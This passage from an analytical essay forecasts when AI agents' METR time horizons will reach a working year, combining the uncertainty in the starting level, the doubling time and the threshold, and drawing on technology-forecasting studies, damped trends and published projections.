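|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (models since 2024) | 300 days: January 2027 | 617 days: December 2027 | 278 hours |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 443 days: June 2027 | 911 days: September 2028 | 111 hours |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 665 days: January 2028 | 1,369 days: December 2029 | 58 hours |

The count starts at the end of March 2026 because METR evaluated the model that month. Starting it in late November would make every date almost eight months too late. The predicted dates for month-long tasks are one to six months earlier than in the calculation that started from Claude Opus 4.5, because the newer model lies above all three lines.

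A newer measurement should replace both the level and the date as soon as possible, because METR warned in May that its readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and the update by Kinniment and colleagues uses longer tasks. METR also says that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models. If METR has not measured the best model, the true starting level is higher and the projected dates are earlier.

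### Adding the errors one at a time

METR's 95% interval for the starting level runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With the middle doubling time, a working year is 678 days away from the high end and 1,030 days away from the low end, so the date could fall anywhere from February 2028 to January 2029. If the starting level is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, however distant the threshold is. The correction METR described in March, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, therefore moves the date by at most 42 days.

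An error in the doubling time, by contrast, grows with the number of doublings left, because it applies to each one. The dates in the fastest and slowest rows of the table are one year apart for a working month and two years apart for a working year. A better measurement of the present level is therefore most useful for a near threshold, since the date for a distant one depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

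The threshold is uncertain too. Halving or doubling it moves the date by 131 days at the middle pace. The choice of unit alone could cause an error that large, because METR times people who are new to a project and thinks those who already know the work would be faster. If they were twice as fast, a year of their work would correspond to 4,000 hours on METR's scale.

Requiring a higher success rate moves the date later. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. That is a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a gap of only four to six times for earlier models. At the middle pace, the 80% horizon would take more than 14 months to reach the level of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by 1.3 doublings and the 80% horizon by only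 half a doubling.

The largest correction to the starting level comes from data on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's, drawn through these two figures, reaches 50% at a little over two hours. Tasks that take a working year are then almost ten doublings away, and at the middle pace agents would reach that level in spring 2030 instead of September 2028.

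OpenAI's figures for March were 23% and 13%. The same rough method gives a horizon of slightly under an hour for that month, so the horizon would have doubled about every five months since. These horizons are far below METR's, but the doubling time is not very different. Naam found much slower growth on OpenAI's tasks, but he used 80% success and covered only June to October. Neither estimate of the growth rate deserves much confidence, because there are only two figures for each month.

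### Combining the errors

Independent errors partly cancel, so a forecaster shouldn't simply assume the worst value of each. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the right doubling time is within a factor of 1.5 of 130.8 days, which covers roughly the range in the table. METR's interval for the starting level, narrowed from 95% to 80%, is about 0.9 doublings either way. Allow one doubling either way for the threshold. Spread over seven doublings, these two errors change the waiting time by factors of about 1.13 and 1.15. The combined factor *F* comes from adding the squares of the logarithms:

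$$(\ln F)^2 = (\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 1.13)^2 + (\ln 1.15)^2$$

This gives *F* = 1.56. Dividing and multiplying 911 days by 1.56 gives an 80% range of 584 to 1,421 days, or November 2027 to February 2030. Uncertainty in the doubling time alone would give a factor of 1.5, so the other two errors add very little. A working month is half as many doublings away, so the same two errors have a larger effect, raising the factor from 1.5 to about 1.8.

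So far the calculation assumes that the trend lasts. The Lindy formula gives a seven-year-old trend a 74% chance of surviving another two and a half years, which leaves 26% for a break. A forecaster has to divide this between directions. As an example, take a 12% chance that growth drops to half its speed midway to the threshold, a 10% chance that it doubles in speed midway, and a 4% chance that it stops first. A halving midway delays the central date from 911 days to 1,367, and a doubling brings it forward to 683. With the same factor of 1.56 around each date, the chances come out as follows:

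| Horizon reaches 2,000 hours by the end of | If the trend lasts | With possible breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 61% | 56% |
| 2029 | 88% | 81% |
| 2030 | 97% | 91% |

The possible breaks move the median by only about five weeks, to the beginning of November 2028, but they extend the 80% range to the end of 2030. The division of the 26% is a judgment, and the later rows depend on it. Setting the chance of a stop at 20%, and lowering the chance that the trend lasts by the same amount as the chance of a stop rises, reduces the figure for 2030 to 75%. There is also some double counting, because the slow and fast doubling times already allow for a modest change of pace.

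Evidence about what could cause a slowdown can improve on these made-up shares. Infobae reports that METR, after its investigation of Anthropic, saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. This finding is still a reason to put most of the chance of a slowdown after 2027, when fewer doublings would remain to be delayed. Whitfill and colleagues also project a late slowdown in compute, beginning in about 2028.

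### How error grows with distance

The factor of 1.5 for the doubling time was an assumption, which can be checked against the record of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

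They tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means going back to a past year, hiding the data from later years, and forecasting them. For each technology and each possible year, they estimated the trend from the last five yearly changes and extended it as far as the data allowed. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years.

Their model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

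Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Unlike a fitted line, this model treats shocks as lasting. If a new process cuts costs by an extra 20% one year, the random-walk forecast starts from the lower cost, whereas a line fitted to all the data implies that costs will go back up to the trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

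To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest value and added τ times the average of the last *m* yearly changes. Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and since they are independent in the simplest version of the model, their variances add up to τ*K*². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast repeats this error every year, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together they give

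$$\text{error variance} \;\propto\; \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

With ten yearly changes in the data, the right side is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead and 20 for a forecast ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 4.3 times as large at ten years as at one. Shocks alone would make it 3.2 times as large. When the forecast covers more years than the data, the error in the drift adds more to the variance than the shocks do, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the number of years ahead.

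The actual errors were larger than this version predicts, with about twice the mean square. Shocks in neighbouring years tended to go the same way, so a good year often followed a good year. Farmer and Lafond added one number for this correlation and chose its value to match the observed errors. The model then fitted well at nearly every distance up to 20 years. With *m* = 10, the two versions give these typical errors, as multiples of the error at one year:

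| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 9.9 |

These results support extrapolation. Forecasts with a stated margin worked even though some of the trends broke, and the errors include those breaks. Progress did not fall significantly short of forecasts up to 11 years ahead, although it was slightly slower than forecast at longer distances. Using a longer history also improved the forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes that the main comparison covered. This counts somewhat against Hilton's advice to fit only as many past years as one is forecasting ahead.

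The main weakness of Farmer and Lafond's study is its choice of technologies. The 13 they left out include nuclear power, whose costs rose, and crude oil. They chose using the complete records, which nobody forecasting at the time could have seen. A trend that looks promising today may later turn out like those 13, so forecast errors could be larger than the study suggests.

This method gives a wide margin even for a well-supported trend. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year. They forecast that the price would probably keep falling, but gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

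The study also found that faster trends are noisier. On average, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks was about three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If this also holds for METR's horizons, seven yearly changes and a forecast of two and a half years give a typical error of

$$0.76 \times \sqrt{2.5 + \frac{2.5^2}{7}} \approx 1.4 \text{ years of growth}$$

The forecast date would then typically be off by about 17 months, and an 80% range would extend about 21 months on either side of September 2028. The range calculated from the factor of 1.56 extends only 11 months earlier and 17 months later, which suggests that it is too narrow, even before allowing for correlated shocks. The comparison is loose, because METR measures ability rather than cost, and its horizons grow faster than anything in the study improved.

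### Damped trends

Forecasting competitions, in which researchers test many methods on the same series, support a further adjustment. A damped trend assumes that growth continues but fades a little each year. If growth is now *b* a year, the total growth over the next *h* years is

$$b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

where φ is slightly below 1. In the M3 competition, whose results Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published in 2000, the methods had to forecast 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. The damped trend was one of the more accurate simple methods, and on average it did better than the same method without damping.

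At 130.8 days per doubling, METR's horizon grows by 2.8 doublings a year. With φ = 0.9, it reaches a working year in the spring of 2029 instead of September 2028. With φ = 0.8, it gets there in August 2030. With φ = 0.7, it never does, because future growth totals only 6.5 doublings and the threshold is 7.0 away. A slowdown too slight to notice in one year's noisy readings can therefore delay reaching a distant threshold by years.

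Damping is a sensible default for a series nobody knows much about. But it would have made forecasts of METR's trend worse since 2024, when growth sped up. A forecaster who restarts the damping every year will also repeat the mistake of the official solar forecasts. A damped curve works best as one of several, weighted by the evidence for a coming slowdown.

### A published projection for October 2028

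Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a similar date by a different route. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and the expected score depends on the difference between them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

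Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, and α describes how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Because different benchmarks cover some of the same models, the scale can link GPT-2-era tests to ones that only recent models can attempt.

The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To interpret these units, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons and found that a model with a score of *C* has a horizon of about exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. They projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

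Checking the projection against the formula turns up two surprises. GPT-5 had a score of 2.65, and adding three years of growth gives these results:

| Yearly gain | Score in October 2028 | Horizon | In weeks of 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 440 hours | 2.6 |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 1,330 hours | 7.9 |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 5,000 hours | 30 |

Both ends of the published interval match, but only if a week means all 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the interval is about 11 to 125 weeks, so a reader who reads the published figures as working weeks will underestimate the forecast by a factor of four. The central figure does not match, since the formula gives about eight 168-hour weeks instead of 17. With either central figure, a working year falls inside the interval, and the projection roughly agrees with the date of September 2028. That agreement is only modest support, because Ho and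 colleagues used METR's horizons for the conversion and many of the same models for the trend.

The match at both ends also shows that the interval allows only for uncertainty in the slope. It does not include any error in the conversion into hours. That conversion explains 85% of the variation in METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale), and Ho and colleagues applied it far beyond the two or three hours that the best models had then reached. They also caution that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, and that a change in what drives progress could make the forecast wrong.

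They tested their method on past data by fitting a line to models released before September 2024. The line slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, just before reasoning models appeared, so the small error is a success. But the test covered only one year, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is over the three years of the projection.

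Revising a forecast at the first sign of a break risks reacting to a false alarm. In simulated data, one automatic method for detecting accelerations detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none.

### Forecasts that were too low

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast with percentiles. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its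 interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Another forecast missed by more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon on tasks it has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their tasks had become almost too easy to measure the horizon.

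Two misses, both on models released in 2026, are too few to justify moving every forecast of AI progress earlier, but they show how quickly a sudden gain can make a forecast look too low. A range calculated from the scatter of past points reflects the kinds of error that have already occurred. It doesn't account for a new training method, a flaw shared by all the tasks, or a scale whose meaning changes at longer durations. Nguyen and Fithian found such a change between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody has enough data to look for another between 16 and 2,000 hours.

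### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Recalculate the date. Find the starting level, the date of that measurement, the doubling time and the threshold, and put them into the formula. Check the units, including what counts as a week.
2. Measure the distance in doublings as well as in years. METR's series covers about 15 doublings, from two seconds to 16 hours, so a working year lies almost half as far again beyond the data.
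3. Change the first year of the fit and the shape of the curve. If the date moves by more than the stated margin, the margin is too narrow.
4. Find out which errors the margin includes. If it covers only the slope, add the starting level, the threshold and the chance of a break in either direction.
5. Look for earlier forecasts made by the same method over the same distance. Good forecasts for one year don't establish the margin for five.
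6. Ask what has to keep growing for the trend to last, by how much, and who will pay for it.
7. Ask what people should be able to observe outside the test when the quantity reaches the threshold.
8. Ask which reading in the next year would change the forecaster's mind. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing on such triggers in advance, and one of theirs is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. For the worked example, a reliable horizon of less than 58 hours at the end of March 2027 would mean that growth since March 2026 had been slower than even the slowest row of the table assumes.
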